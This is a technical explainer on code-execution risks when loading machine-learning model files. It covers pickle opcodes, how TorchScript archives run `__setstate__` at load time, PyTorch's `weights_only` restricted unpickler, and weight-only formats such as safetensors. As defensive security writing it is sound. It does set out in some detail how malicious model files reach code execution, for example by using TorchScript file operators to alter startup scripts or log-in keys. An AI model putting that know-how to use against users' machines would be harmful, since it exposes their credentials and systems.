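# Code execution when loading TorchScript and ONNX models, and how weight-only formats change the risk

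## What a model file holds and what loading it does

People often download trained machine-learning models from public sites such as the Hugging Face Hub and open them with software such as PyTorch. Some model files hold only numbers. Others also hold a program, or the names of code and files that the loading software then uses, so opening a stranger's model can run a stranger's code. TorchScript, which is part of the PyTorch library, and ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which works across libraries, both store a model's computation together with its numbers. A weight-only format such as safetensors, from the company Hugging Face, stores the numbers and some descriptive data but no instructions for a computer to run.

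### A single layer as a file

A single linear layer, y = Wx + b, is enough to show the parts of a model. Here x is a list of input numbers, W is a table of learned numbers, b is a list of learned numbers, and y is the output. If the rows of W are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), and b is (1, −1), then the input x = (2, 1, 0) gives Wx = (2, 3) and y = (3, 2).

The eight learned numbers are the model's weights. Software stores them in arrays called tensors, and at four bytes each they take up 32 bytes. To run the model, a second machine also needs the tensors' names (W and b), their shapes (six of the numbers form a table with two rows), and their number type (32-bit floating point). Finally, it needs the instructions to multiply and then add. Stored instructions of this kind are called a computation graph, and each named operation in the graph is an operator. The ONNX documentation uses the same layer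 as an introductory example and writes it as Add(MatMul(X, A), B), where A and B are the weights. The input X is on the left because each of its rows is one input.

The compiled routine that does the multiplication is called a kernel. It is part of the runtime, the software that loads and runs the model, such as ONNX Runtime or PyTorch. The model file ordinarily gives only the operator's name, and the runtime supplies the kernel.

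Formats differ in how much of this they store. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, sort them along two lines. A self-contained format has everything that one loading call needs to restore the model, while other formats hold the weights and leave the user to find the model's definition. Separately, a code-based format saves program objects, and a data-based format describes the model's structure in a neutral notation such as JSON. For the linear layer, the main families look like this:

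| Format | What the file holds | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle of a whole model | W, b, and instructions for rebuilding the layer object, with its class given by name | The Python code of that class |
| PyTorch weights file | W and b under their names, still encoded as a pickle | The layer's definition |
| Keras archive (.keras) | W and b, and a JSON description that gives the layer's class by name | The Python code of that class, usually Keras itself |
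| TorchScript archive | W, b, and code for the layer | The kernels |
| ONNX, TensorFlow SavedModel | W, b, and a graph with the multiplication and the addition | The kernels |
| safetensors | W and b, with names, shapes and number types | The layer's definition |

Load time runs from when the runtime opens the file until the model is ready for its first input. For the linear layer, the runtime reads the file, allocates memory, copies in W and b, and matches each operation to a kernel. Inference time is when the loaded model processes inputs. In this example, the runtime receives x and multiplies it by W. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds training as a further phase.

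Load-time code runs before the model receives any input, so a person who loads a model just to list its layers, or to test it before deciding whether to trust it, has already run that code. Some attacks run only at inference time, and a check that covers loading alone would miss them. The 2025 survey cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which TensorFlow's own functions gave a model access to files and the network during inference.

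### How Python reads a pickle

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch's ordinary save function uses it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle model as of March 2025.

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine", although it looks like a data file. The machine has a stack, where instructions add and remove objects at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects that will be used again. It has no loops or conditionals, so it runs each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. The object then on top of the stack is the result.

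The documentation page for Python's *pickletools*, a module that can list a pickle's instructions without carrying them out, lists the instructions for the pair (1, 2). With a column added on the right for the state of the stack after each step, the listing is:

```
    0: \x80 PROTO      3     stack: empty
    2: K    BININT1    1     stack: 1
    4: K    BININT1    2     stack: 1, 2
    6: \x86 TUPLE2           stack: (1, 2)
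    7: q    BINPUT     0     stack: (1, 2)
    9: .    STOP             stack: empty
```

Each line shows, from left to right, an instruction's position in the file, its code, its name and any argument. PROTO declares version 3 of the format. Each BININT1 puts a small integer on the stack, first 1 and then 2. TUPLE2 replaces them with the pair (1, 2). BINPUT copies the pair into slot 0 of the memo, and STOP returns the pair as the result.

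Integers and pairs have instructions of their own. A neural-network layer does not, since the people who designed pickle could not know which classes other programmers would write. Pickle therefore stores a class or function by name, without its code, and the reader finds the code on the machine where it is running. Three instructions do most of this work:

- GLOBAL takes the name of a module and the name of something in it, imports the module if necessary, and puts the named class or function on the stack.
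- REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the returned value back.
- BUILD finishes an object by restoring its saved state, which can involve calling a method of the object's class.

Programmers have legitimate uses for this mechanism. A class can define a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class that registers a function for reading weights from a file. A pickle of any model with such a tensor includes a call to that function, which runs when the pickle is loaded.

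Even plain data can require a call. Early versions of the format had no instruction for raw bytes, so Python saved the bytes `abc` as text, along with a request to convert the text. This is part of a listing that the Python developers keep in their source code as a test, with the memo instructions left out:

```
   19: c    GLOBAL     '_codecs encode'
   37: (    MARK
   38: X    BINUNICODE 'abc'
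   48: X    BINUNICODE 'latin1'
   61: t    TUPLE      (MARK at 37)
   64: R    REDUCE
```

GLOBAL fetches Python's text-encoding function. MARK records a position on the stack, the next instructions push two strings above it, and TUPLE collects them into a tuple of arguments. REDUCE calls the function with those arguments and leaves the resulting bytes on the stack. Reading back even this saved list of numbers, text and bytes involves a function call.

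The pickle machine does not limit REDUCE to harmless functions such as the text encoder. By default, according to the manual for Python's *pickle*, the reader imports any class or function named in the data. The manual gives the example of a short handwritten pickle that makes the reader pass a command to the operating system; the command only prints a greeting. The reader can just as easily import the standard library's functions for starting programs, deleting files and opening network connections. An attacker need not hide code in the model file, because the necessary code is already installed on the victim's computer. The pickle machine has no loops, but this does not protect the victim, since the functions that the machine calls can do whatever Python can do.

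Up to Python 2.2, REDUCE called an ordinary function only if someone had marked or registered it as safe. The developers removed this partial check in version 2.3, and their comments describe "the abandonment of any pretense" that untrusted pickles might be safe to load. Nobody had done a sufficient security analysis, and the developers saw no use that would justify the effort. A restricted unpickler restores a limit by replacing the lookup behind GLOBAL with one that accepts only listed names.

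The finished object also doesn't record the calls that the file reader made while building it. Loading may therefore have done something else even if the model loads without an error and predicts well.

### Three routes from a file to unwanted execution

Published tables that mark model formats as safe or unsafe disagree about ONNX. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the formats with no known exposure to code injection. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) marks it unsafe. Casey and colleagues put a command in the descriptive text of an ONNX file, but the command runs only if the victim also uses a script that extracts the text and executes it. By that standard, almost any file that can hold text is unsafe. It is more useful to ask how a file's contents could come to run, which can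 happen in three ways.

Execution by design happens when the loader carries out instructions in the file, as it is supposed to. Pickle is the clearest example. TorchScript archives contain code, and a TensorFlow SavedModel contains a graph whose operators can do more than arithmetic. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs". It does not count the risks it lists under secure use as vulnerabilities. A user who reports that an untrusted model ran code should not expect a patch, because the software worked as intended.

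Execution by reference happens when the file contains a name or a path and the loader uses whatever it finds there. (A pickle also contains names, but it includes the instruction to call the named function, so it belongs under execution by design.) The .keras archive shows how this can happen with a file of pure data. Its JSON description lists layers by name, and JSON cannot execute anything. In 2025 Digregorio and colleagues found that the description could name a Python function from outside Keras in place of a layer. Keras looked up the function and called it while building the model, even with the protective option `safe_mode` turned on. Keras 3.9 restricted the lookup to a short list of modules, mostly its own. The researchers then found that functions inside Keras were enough to bypass the restriction, and the maintainers had to tighten it again.

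A reference can also point to files that came with the model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes how setting `trust_remote_code=True` in Hugging Face's transformers library lets it run Python files from the model's repository during loading. The weights in such a repository may contain no code. Other references point to data, such as a separate weights file, and the danger is that the loader reads an unrelated file on the victim's disk.

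A defect in the loader can let a model file run code even if the file contains no instruction to run code and names no code to run. A model file records lengths and positions, such as how many bytes a tensor occupies and where they start. Loaders in languages such as C++ use these values to decide where to read and write in memory. If a file declares a false length and the loader fails to check it, the loader may write past the end of the memory it set aside and overwrite something else, in the worst case a value that determines which code the processor runs next. Python's pickle disassembler includes a check of this kind. In one test in its source code, a string declares a length of 50,331,648 bytes when only six remain, and the reader stops with an error.

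Code meant to make loading safe can itself have defects. PyTorch's restricted unpickler reads pickles but refuses functions that are not on an allowlist. An advisory in GitLab's database, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, reports that a crafted file could corrupt memory in this unpickler and potentially lead to arbitrary code execution.

The remedy depends on the route. Updating the runtime removes a known defect, but when execution is by design, the user has to change the format or restrict the reader. References fall between these two cases, and the people responsible do not always agree on who should address them. When Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` for its older HDF5 files, Google's security team declined to treat it as something to fix, saying it no longer considered the option a security boundary.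 The Keras maintainers fixed it anyway in version 3.11.3.

### What the attacker controls and what the code can reach

The usual threat model for model loading assumes that the attacker controls only the file. The attacker can write it from scratch or alter someone else's, then publish it on a model hub or send it directly to the victim. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's computer and, in the 2025 version of the threat model, no influence over the victim's loading settings. The victim only loads the model, using a copy of PyTorch or Keras that may have bugs but has not been tampered with.

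A familiar name on the repository does not rule this out. Attackers can use leaked access tokens to publish from a reputable account, as Zhao and colleagues point out, or register a model name that a respected organisation has abandoned.

The threat model excludes weights altered to make the model give wrong or harmful answers. Such tampering is a real problem, but it concerns the model's predictions, and a file with no executable content is just as vulnerable to it.

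Any code that runs has the permissions of the process that loaded the model. On a personal computer, it can normally read everything the user can open without retyping a password, including documents, keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials in configuration files, and often the browser's stored logins. A company's training job or prediction server may expose fewer personal files but more valuable targets, such as customer data, access tokens in environment variables, and internal services that can't be reached from the public internet. Most of these processes can also make outgoing network connections, so the code can send out what it finds.

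Zhao and colleagues ran a detector over more than 705,000 Hugging Face models and found 91 malicious ones, roughly one in 7,700. The true number could be higher, because the count includes only what the detector recognised. Some of the malicious files stole browser credentials, and some gathered information about the system. Others opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The malicious pickles that Kellas and colleagues collected for their tests contained similar code, including some that read sensitive files.

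Loading a model requires almost none of this access. In the 2026 study, Digregorio and colleagues recorded the requests that benign models made to the operating system and used them to write lists of permitted actions for PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. Each list covered one library in one phase, and the longest had 21 entries. Matrix arithmetic generates no such requests. To load y = Wx + b from a local disk, a process has to read a file and set aside memory, and the researchers consider it suspicious if the process also contacts a remote server.

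## What runs when a TorchScript file is loaded

TorchScript is a restricted form of Python that PyTorch can compile, save to a file and run without Python. Researchers usually write and train PyTorch models in Python, but a company may want to run the finished model in a C++ server or a phone app that has no Python interpreter. The weights alone are of little use there because the instructions for using them exist only as Python code. A TorchScript file therefore stores the program together with the weights. A user can save it from a Python process and load it in one that, in PyTorch's words, has "no Python dependency".

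PyTorch's *TorchScript* reference page (2018) lists two main ways to produce a TorchScript program. Scripting compiles a model's source code, including its loops and conditionals. Tracing runs the model once on an example input and records the operations. `torch.jit.save` writes either kind of program to a file, and `torch.jit.load` reads it back. The file name usually ends in .pt, but PyTorch weights files often have the same ending, so the name does not show whether a file contains a program.

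PyTorch is retiring TorchScript. The reference page carried a deprecation notice by July 2025, and PyTorch describes version 2.10 as the formal deprecation. That release added warnings to the `torch.jit` functions, which PyTorch does not guarantee will work in Python 3.14. PyTorch recommends `torch.export` instead of scripting and tracing. It records a model as a graph and saves it in its own format, the PT2 archive. A separate runtime, ExecuTorch, replaces TorchScript's on phones and other small devices.

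PyTorch has deprecated TorchScript but still includes its loader, and the developers have worked to keep old files usable. For example, integer division changed between PyTorch 1.5 and 1.6, but version 1.6 preserves the old behaviour for models saved in 1.5. A TorchScript file from several years ago may still load today, so anyone who receives one needs to know what loading it does.

### Inside the archive

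A TorchScript file is normally a ZIP archive. Any unzip tool can unpack it, and unpacking runs none of the code inside. For the linear layer y = Wx + b, the contents would look roughly like this:

```
model.pt
├── code/
│   ├── __torch__.py             the layer's program, as text
│   └── __torch__.py.debug_pkl   positions in the original source
├── data.pkl                     the layer object and its attributes
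├── constants.pkl                constant tensors used in the program
├── data/
│   ├── 0                        the numbers in W
│   └── 1                        the numbers in b
└── version                      a number for compatibility checks
```

The `code/` folder holds the program as readable text. PyTorch's *TorchScript serialization*, a design document for developers, describes how PyTorch generates this text. PyTorch compiles each method of the model into a computation graph, then prints the graph as Python source when the user saves the model. Each class's full name determines its file, so `foo.bar.Baz` goes into `code/foo/bar.py`. A class defined at the top level of the user's script gets the prefix `__torch__` and goes into `__torch__.py`. The `.debug_pkl` file beside it links each piece of generated text to the original source line, so that error messages can point to that line.

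PyTorch generates all this text when it saves a model, but the text is an ordinary file in a ZIP archive, so anyone can change it before passing the model on.

The `code/` directory does not contain `__init__`, the method that sets up a new Python object. PyTorch does not compile it because the archive stores the result of that set-up in `data.pkl`. This pickle describes the top-level module (PyTorch's word for a model or a part of one), including its attributes and all the smaller modules inside it. It gives the name of each module's class, while the code for the class is in `code/`.

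Tensors have their own files in `data/` because they are often too large for the pickle format and because the developers wanted the runtime to be able to map them directly from disk into memory.

The remaining pickle, `constants.pkl`, holds the constant tensors that the code refers to. PyTorch prints short constants, such as the 10 in `x + 10`, directly in the code. A tensor may have millions of entries, so PyTorch prints a reference such as `CONSTANTS.c0` instead. The tensors can't be stored in `data.pkl` because the loader needs the code to read that file, and it needs the constants to load the code.

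The files in a TorchScript archive's `code/` directory contain valid Python syntax, and Python's `pickle` module can read `data.pkl`. This helps developers inspect their own models, but reading a stranger's `data.pkl` with `pickle` is dangerous because `pickle` doesn't limit what the file can call. `torch.jit.load` uses a different, much more restricted reader.

The function also accepts files that use a binary format called FlatBuffers instead of ZIP. According to the loader's source code, these files also include program text and constants, so a file that fails to unzip may still contain a program.

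### What the loader does, in order

Most of `torch.jit.load` is written in C++. The version in PyTorch's *import.cpp*, from release 2.6, goes through these steps for a ZIP archive:

1. It reads `constants.pkl` and puts the constants into a numbered table.
2. It starts to read `data.pkl`, which describes the top-level module and everything inside it.
3. When the pickle names a class that the loader has not yet met, the loader finds the class in `code/` and compiles it.
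4. When the pickle supplies the saved state of an object, the loader rebuilds the object. If the class defines a method named `__setstate__`, along with its counterpart `__getstate__`, the loader runs `__setstate__` on the saved state. Otherwise it copies the saved values into the object one by one.
5. It replaces a few outdated operators in the finished module and returns the module to the user.

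The loader repeats the third and fourth steps until it has handled every class and object in the pickle. The third step compiles the text of a class's methods into graphs but does not run the methods. The fourth step runs code from the file before the model has received any input.

PyTorch took `__setstate__` from Python, where it lets a class define how to restore a saved object. For example, if a layer arranges its weights to suit one type of processor, `__getstate__` can save the plain numbers and `__setstate__` can rearrange them on the machine that loads the model. PyTorch's *Add support for __getstate__/__setstate__ on module*, the change that brought the two methods to TorchScript modules, requires both to be TorchScript functions. `__getstate__` takes no arguments and returns a state, and `__setstate__` takes a state of the same type and returns nothing.

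After `__setstate__` finishes, the loader checks that every required attribute of the new object has a value, and stops with an error if one doesn't. This catches an author's mistakes, but the check does not cover anything else the method did.

An object anywhere in the model can trigger `__setstate__`. The pickle describes a module's parts before it completes the module, so the `__setstate__` of a deeply nested layer runs before that of the whole network. The method can also call other methods and functions in the archive. A reviewer who looks only at the top-level class could miss code that runs during loading.

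The method `forward`, which computes a model's output, runs later. The loader compiles it, and it then sits unused until someone gives the model an input. A user who only loads the file never runs malicious code in `forward`, but has already run every `__setstate__` that applies to an object in it. (One optional setting blurs this line. `_restore_shapes`, which is off by default, uses example inputs stored in the file to work out the sizes of tensors during loading.)

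Advisories do not always distinguish code that runs when a model is loaded from code that runs when it is executed. Palo Alto Networks' *TorchScript Model Arbitrary Code Execution Suspected at Model Load Time* refers to load time in its title, but its text describes code that runs when the user executes the model. Code can run at either point, depending on which method contains it.

### A harmless example

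The following module adds 10 to its input. It also has an attribute, `loads`, that counts how many times someone has loaded it:

```python
import torch

class Counted(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.loads = 0

    @torch.jit.export
    def __getstate__(self):
        return (self.loads, self.training)

    @torch.jit.export
    def __setstate__(self, state):
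        self.loads = state[0] + 1
        self.training = state[1]

    def forward(self, x):
        return x + 10

torch.jit.script(Counted()).save("counted.pt")

loaded = torch.jit.load("counted.pt")
print(loaded.loads)                    # 1
print(loaded(torch.tensor([5.0])))     # tensor([15.])
```

The `@torch.jit.export` decorator makes PyTorch compile a method that `forward` does not call. PyTorch gives every module a Boolean attribute called `training`. It is `True` here, and `__setstate__` has to restore it because it would otherwise be empty at the loader's final check.

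| Moment | What happens | Value of `loads` |
|---|---|---|
| `Counted()` | Python runs `__init__` | 0 |
| `torch.jit.script` | PyTorch compiles the other three methods and runs none of them | 0 |
| `save` | PyTorch runs `__getstate__` and stores the pair (0, True) in `data.pkl` | 0 |
| `load`, finding the class | The loader reads the name `__torch__.Counted` and compiles the class from `code/__torch__.py` | no value yet |
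| `load`, restoring the object | The loader creates an empty object and runs `__setstate__` on (0, True) | 1 |
| `load`, final check | The loader confirms that `loads` and `training` have values | 1 |
| `loaded(...)` | The runtime runs `forward` on the input 5 and returns 15 | 1 |

The archive contains 0, but the loaded module has 1 because `torch.jit.load` ran the addition on the machine that loaded the file. This happened before any call to `forward`, and `__init__` did not run again.

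If the user saves the loaded module and loads it again, `loads` becomes 2. PyTorch's designers set a goal in their document that repeated saving and loading should leave a model unchanged. The loader does not enforce this goal, because it can't determine in advance what a `__setstate__` method will do.

The line that adds 1 could be replaced with any other TorchScript code, such as a loop of a thousand steps or a call to another function in the archive, and that code would run at the same moment. The danger depends on what TorchScript code can do.

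### What TorchScript code can reach

TorchScript can do much less than Python. PyTorch describes it as a "statically-typed subset" of the language, so the compiler has to know the type of every value before the program runs. Python programs usually reach the operating system by importing standard library modules, but according to PyTorch, the only Python module TorchScript supports is *math*. PyTorch also does not allow a model that calls ordinary Python functions to be saved. A saved TorchScript model therefore can't call the functions that Python pickles use to start programs or open network connections.

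The reader for `data.pkl` is narrow as well. Python's pickle reader and the C++ one in PyTorch's *unpickler.cpp* understand many of the same instructions, but the instructions have different effects:

| | Python's pickle reader | TorchScript's reader |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the format | All | Version 2 only |
| GLOBAL, given a name | Imports the module of that name from the user's machine | Checks a fixed list of known names, then looks for a class in the archive's `code/` folder |
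| REDUCE | Calls whatever function GLOBAL fetched | Rebuilds a value of a known type, or restores an object of the class |
| BUILD | Restores an object's state, which can involve calling one of its methods | Does the same as REDUCE |
| Code that can run | Any installed Python code | The reader's own C++ routines, and `__setstate__` methods written in TorchScript |

The text encoder from the earlier pickle listing, `_codecs encode`, is not on the fixed list in TorchScript's reader, so the loader looks for a class called `encode` in `code/_codecs.py`. A normal archive has no such file, so loading fails. If someone put a class there, it would have the same limits as any other TorchScript class.

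Most names on the fixed list stand for plain data, such as tensors, lists of integers and complex numbers. But in versions of PyTorch built with support for distributed computing, one name lets the reader restore a reference to an object on another machine, and the reader then notifies that machine.

TorchScript code does its work by calling operators, and the limits on the language do not apply inside an operator. A hostile `__setstate__` can therefore be more dangerous than one restricted to arithmetic, which could only loop forever or use up memory until the user stopped the process. In PyTorch's example of compilation, a short function adds two inputs, multiplies the result and takes a hyperbolic tangent. The compiler turns it into a graph that lists the operators `aten::add`, `aten::mul` and `aten::tanh`. The kernel behind each name runs with all the permissions of the process.

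TorchScript supports most tensor methods and most functions in the main `torch` library, which makes sense for a tool meant to run existing models with few changes. An operator can therefore be available because PyTorch has a function of that name, whether or not a model would need it to make a prediction.

TorchScript has over 2,000 built-in operators, according to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of a Black Hat USA talk by Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song. The two Alibaba Cloud security engineers searched these operators for ones an attacker could use, and found that they could write files with `save` and read them with `from_file`.

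Both operators have ordinary uses. `from_file`, for instance, lets a program treat a file on disk as a tensor's memory, which can be useful for a dataset that is too big to copy. According to PyTorch's documentation, the caller supplies the file name and chooses whether to share the memory. If the memory is shared, PyTorch creates the file if necessary and writes every change to the tensor back to it. Otherwise, changes to the tensor do not affect the file. If a stranger wrote the model, the stranger chooses the file name, and PyTorch opens the file with the permissions of the person who loads the model.

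TorchScript is a richer language than pickle, with loops and conditionals, but its programs can call only the operators the runtime provides. Their safety depends on what those operators can do, and some can access files.

### From writing a file to running code

An operator that writes files can indirectly cause code to run, because computers run or trust certain files automatically. A command-line shell runs a startup script when the user opens a terminal, the operating system reads a schedule of tasks, and a Python program loads modules from known folders when it starts. If an attacker can change one of these files, the attacker's instructions run the next time a program reads it.

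A file that contains no instructions can also give an attacker access. The security company JFrog describes an example in TensorFlow, whose graphs can write files too. Many servers keep a list of the cryptographic keys that can be used to log in to an account. If a model adds the attacker's key to this list, the attacker can later log in normally and run any command the account's owner could run.

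The attack works only if the process that loads the model has permission to write to a useful location, and another program then reads the file and accepts the form of its content. Permission is rarely an obstacle on a personal computer, because users can normally change their own startup scripts and log-in keys. The attack is much harder if the loading process can write only to an empty temporary folder.

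The delay also makes the attack harder to notice, because the harmful code may run hours later, in a different program, after the process that loaded the model has ended. Someone who looks for suspicious new programs only during loading would miss it.

Palo Alto Networks lists rewriting known model files among the possible effects of a malicious TorchScript model, so other models on the same machine could also be targets. If an attacker replaces a trusted model stored as a pickle, the replacement can run code the next time a colleague loads it, even if the colleague doesn't know about the original download.

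Reading files gives an attacker less power, but it can expose secrets. In another of JFrog's TensorFlow examples, the model reads a system file and returns the contents as its output. On a public prediction server, that output could go to whoever sent the request.

In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025), a talk at the DEF CON security conference, Zhou and Song reported using weaknesses in TorchScript to run code of their choice on the machine that loads the model. According to Conference Intel's summary, they confirmed the attack against Hugging Face's transformers library and vLLM, a program for serving language models. They also found a heap overflow, a type of memory error.

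An update can fix the heap overflow, but the file operators work as documented. To remove them from TorchScript, PyTorch would have to break any model that uses them legitimately or start limiting which operators a loaded file may call.

Researchers have continued to find memory errors that a TorchScript file can trigger. Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports on a three-stage attack, presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, in which a malicious model file exploits such an error to run code. The researchers demonstrated it on a live installation of the search software OpenSearch.

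### PyTorch's warning and current releases

The PyTorch documentation for *torch.jit.load* warns that an attacker can construct malicious pickle data that runs arbitrary code during loading, so users should never load a file that comes from an untrusted source or that someone may have tampered with.

The advice is right, but the explanation is incomplete because it puts the danger in the pickle data. That is true of Python's pickle reader, but TorchScript's own reader does not import Python functions. The attack uses the pickle mainly to name a class and supply its state, while the instructions that read or write a file are in `code/`. A user who took the warning literally might examine `data.pkl`, find only tensors and a layer name, and wrongly conclude that the archive was safe. Palo Alto Networks gives the better rule of treating a TorchScript model as a package of executable code.

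`torch.jit.load` gives the user no way to turn off `__setstate__` or limit the operators it can call. Its four arguments specify the file, the device on which to place the tensors, any extra files to read from the archive, and whether to restore shapes. The C++ code in version 2.6 compiles the class and runs the method without checking its operators against a list.

Later releases have kept this arrangement. In the source code of a release that includes the deprecation warnings, `torch.jit.load` checks that the path exists and is not a folder, checks the chosen device, and passes the file to the C++ loader. PyTorch's C++ reference for version 2.6 still lists the function that runs `__setstate__`, on the page *Function torch::jit::ObjLoaderFunc*. PyTorch's documentation describes no restriction on the file operators for models loaded this way. Unless a future release announces one, users should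 assume that a TorchScript file can use these operators.

The deprecation warning contains advice to switch to torch.export but no security information, so it does not help users decide whether to trust a file. Many users will not see it, because Python by default hides deprecation warnings that come from inside a library. The security warning appears only in the documentation, and `torch.jit.load` does not display it.

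This behaviour is consistent with PyTorch's security policy, which treats models as programs. PyTorch did accept one of Zhou and Song's findings as a vulnerability, CVE-2025-32434, because `torch.load` could pass a TorchScript file to the same engine even when the user set `weights_only=True`.

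## What PyTorch's weights_only setting covers

Most people open PyTorch files with `torch.load` and use `torch.jit.load` only when they know they have a TorchScript model. With `weights_only=False`, `torch.load` reads pickles with Python's own unpickler, which can call any installed function. With `weights_only=True`, it uses a restricted unpickler that PyTorch's developers wrote for files of weights. Researchers have found cases where this setting fails because the file goes to another reader, where the restriction does not apply, and cases where the restricted unpickler itself has a defect.

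### How the restricted unpickler works

PyTorch's developers recommend saving a model as a state dict, a dictionary that lists the model's tensors by name. The following program saves the weights of the linear layer y = Wx + b in this way. It also saves a complete layer object, then loads both files with the setting on:

```python
import torch

W = torch.tensor([[1., 0., 2.], [0., 3., 1.]])
b = torch.tensor([1., -1.])
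torch.save({"W": W, "b": b}, "weights.pt")
torch.save(torch.nn.Linear(3, 2), "layer.pt")

torch.load("weights.pt", weights_only=True)   # returns W and b
torch.load("layer.pt", weights_only=True)     # stops with an UnpicklingError
```

The dictionary loads normally. The second file names the class `torch.nn.modules.linear.Linear`, which is not on the unpickler's list, so loading stops there.

`weights.pt` is a ZIP archive with a pickle inside it. Without the memo instructions, the part of the pickle that describes W looks roughly like this:

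```
EMPTY_DICT                                       a new dictionary
MARK
BINUNICODE  'W'
GLOBAL      'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'    a PyTorch function
MARK
...         'storage', FloatStorage, '0', 'cpu', 6
BINPERSID                                        the six numbers in data/0
...         starting position, shape (2, 3), other properties
TUPLE
REDUCE                                           calls the function
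...         the same steps for b
SETITEMS                                         puts W and b into the dictionary
STOP
```

BINPERSID refers to data stored outside the pickle, here the file `data/0`, which holds the six numbers in W. REDUCE passes these numbers and the tensor's properties to `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, which returns the tensor. Loading even plain weights requires function calls, so the restricted unpickler can't forbid all of them.

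Instead, it limits which functions a file can call. In release 2.6, PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* accepts 34 pickle instructions and stops at any other. Four of these can fetch or run code, and each has its own check:

- GLOBAL looks up a name in a fixed dictionary of permitted classes and functions. If the name is missing, loading stops. Python's reader would import the module at this point, but the restricted unpickler imports nothing.
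- REDUCE calls a function only if the function is in that dictionary.
- NEWOBJ creates an object only if its class is in the dictionary.
- BUILD restores the state of an object only if the object's type is permitted.

The dictionary contains PyTorch's tensor and number types, a few basic Python types such as sets and complex numbers, and about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors. It also contains the text encoder `_codecs.encode`, so the restricted unpickler permits the call in the Python developers' test pickle, which TorchScript's reader would reject.

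The list has grown over time. The change that introduced the setting, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, used an unpickler that permitted only basic values and containers and a few PyTorch types. Release 2.6 also handles sparse, nested and quantized tensors, each of which needs its own rebuilding function. These additions let more models load with the setting on but also give attackers more code to search for defects.

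Users can also extend the list of allowed classes and functions. `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals` keeps an addition on the list until the program removes it or ends, while `safe_globals` keeps it there for one block of code. `safe_globals` is safer because an addition made for a trusted file would otherwise apply to every file the program loads later. Once a user adds a class, the unpickler can call its `__setstate__` method, which is ordinary Python code without TorchScript's limits.

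PyTorch never accepts names from four modules (`sys`, `os`, `posix` and `nt`), even if the user tries to add them. It leaves all other names to the user's judgement. A helper function lists the names in a file that are not yet permitted, but PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* warns that it can miss types that Python creates during loading, such as some of NumPy's number types.

### The default since PyTorch 2.6

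PyTorch introduced `weights_only` with a default of `False`, so the setting protected only people who knew about it. PyTorch 2.4 began warning that the default would change, and PyTorch 2.6 made it `True`. *BC-Breaking Change*, Mikayla Gawarecki's announcement of the change, gives the example of an intern at ByteDance who attacked model training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into saved model files.

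The change stopped some old files from loading. State dicts of plain tensors still load, but complete model objects do not, and files with NumPy arrays or specialised tensor types may need additions to the list. A program that specifies its own pickle module also gets the old default of `False`.

Two environment variables can change the setting in programs that the user can't easily edit. `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns it on for every call to `torch.load`, even calls that pass `weights_only=False`. `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns it off, but only for calls that do not specify a value. Anyone who relies on the new default should therefore check that the second variable is not set.

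The error messages are another weakness. When the restricted unpickler rejects a name, PyTorch displays a message that loading with `weights_only=False` will likely succeed, but that this can run arbitrary code and the user should do it only with a trusted file. A user who wants to get the model working may follow the suggestion and ignore the warning.

A rejection means that loading the file requires something beyond plain weights. It does not prove that the file is malicious, since an ordinary linear layer also causes a rejection. If the file comes from a stranger, the user can ask for a state dict or another format instead of turning off the restriction.

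### What PyTorch counts as a vulnerability

PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that "Pytorch models are programs". Its advice on secure use covers untrusted models, untrusted inputs, private data and distributed computing, none of which the policy counts as vulnerabilities.

This rules out many reports that would count as serious vulnerabilities in other software. For example, PyTorch would not accept a report that `torch.jit.load` ran a stranger's program, or that someone recovered private training data from published weights. It also excludes attacks through `torch.distributed`, which connects machines that train a model together. `torch.distributed` doesn't check who is connecting, and anyone with access to the network can use it to run code. GitLab's *PyTorch* includes an advisory about unsafe deserialization in the distributed software, which its publishers later withdrew because it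 described "known functionality".

It is harder to tell whether a failure of `weights_only=True` counts as a vulnerability. The policy discusses the setting in its advice on untrusted models, which seems to exclude such failures. But the version released with PyTorch 2.6 also described the setting as "secure to our knowledge", while noting that it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors. Users could reasonably take this as a promise of security, and PyTorch has accepted at least one report that the setting failed.

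In October 2025, PyTorch documented the limits of `weights_only`. The setting does not protect against denial of service, such as a file that uses up the computer's memory. PyTorch's developers try to prevent memory corruption but say it might still be possible. A file can also load without error and return objects that corrupt memory later, when the user's program uses them.

PyTorch gives sparse tensors as an example of such objects. A sparse tensor saves space by storing only its non-zero numbers and their positions. If a tensor has room for five numbers but the file gives a position of 900, a loader that doesn't check positions may accept 900 as an ordinary integer, and a later calculation may then read or write outside the tensor's memory. According to the *torch.load* documentation for PyTorch 2.14, the loader now always checks these positions when `weights_only=True`. This check can't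 help if the file stores the positions and values as separate ordinary tensors and the user's own code combines them.

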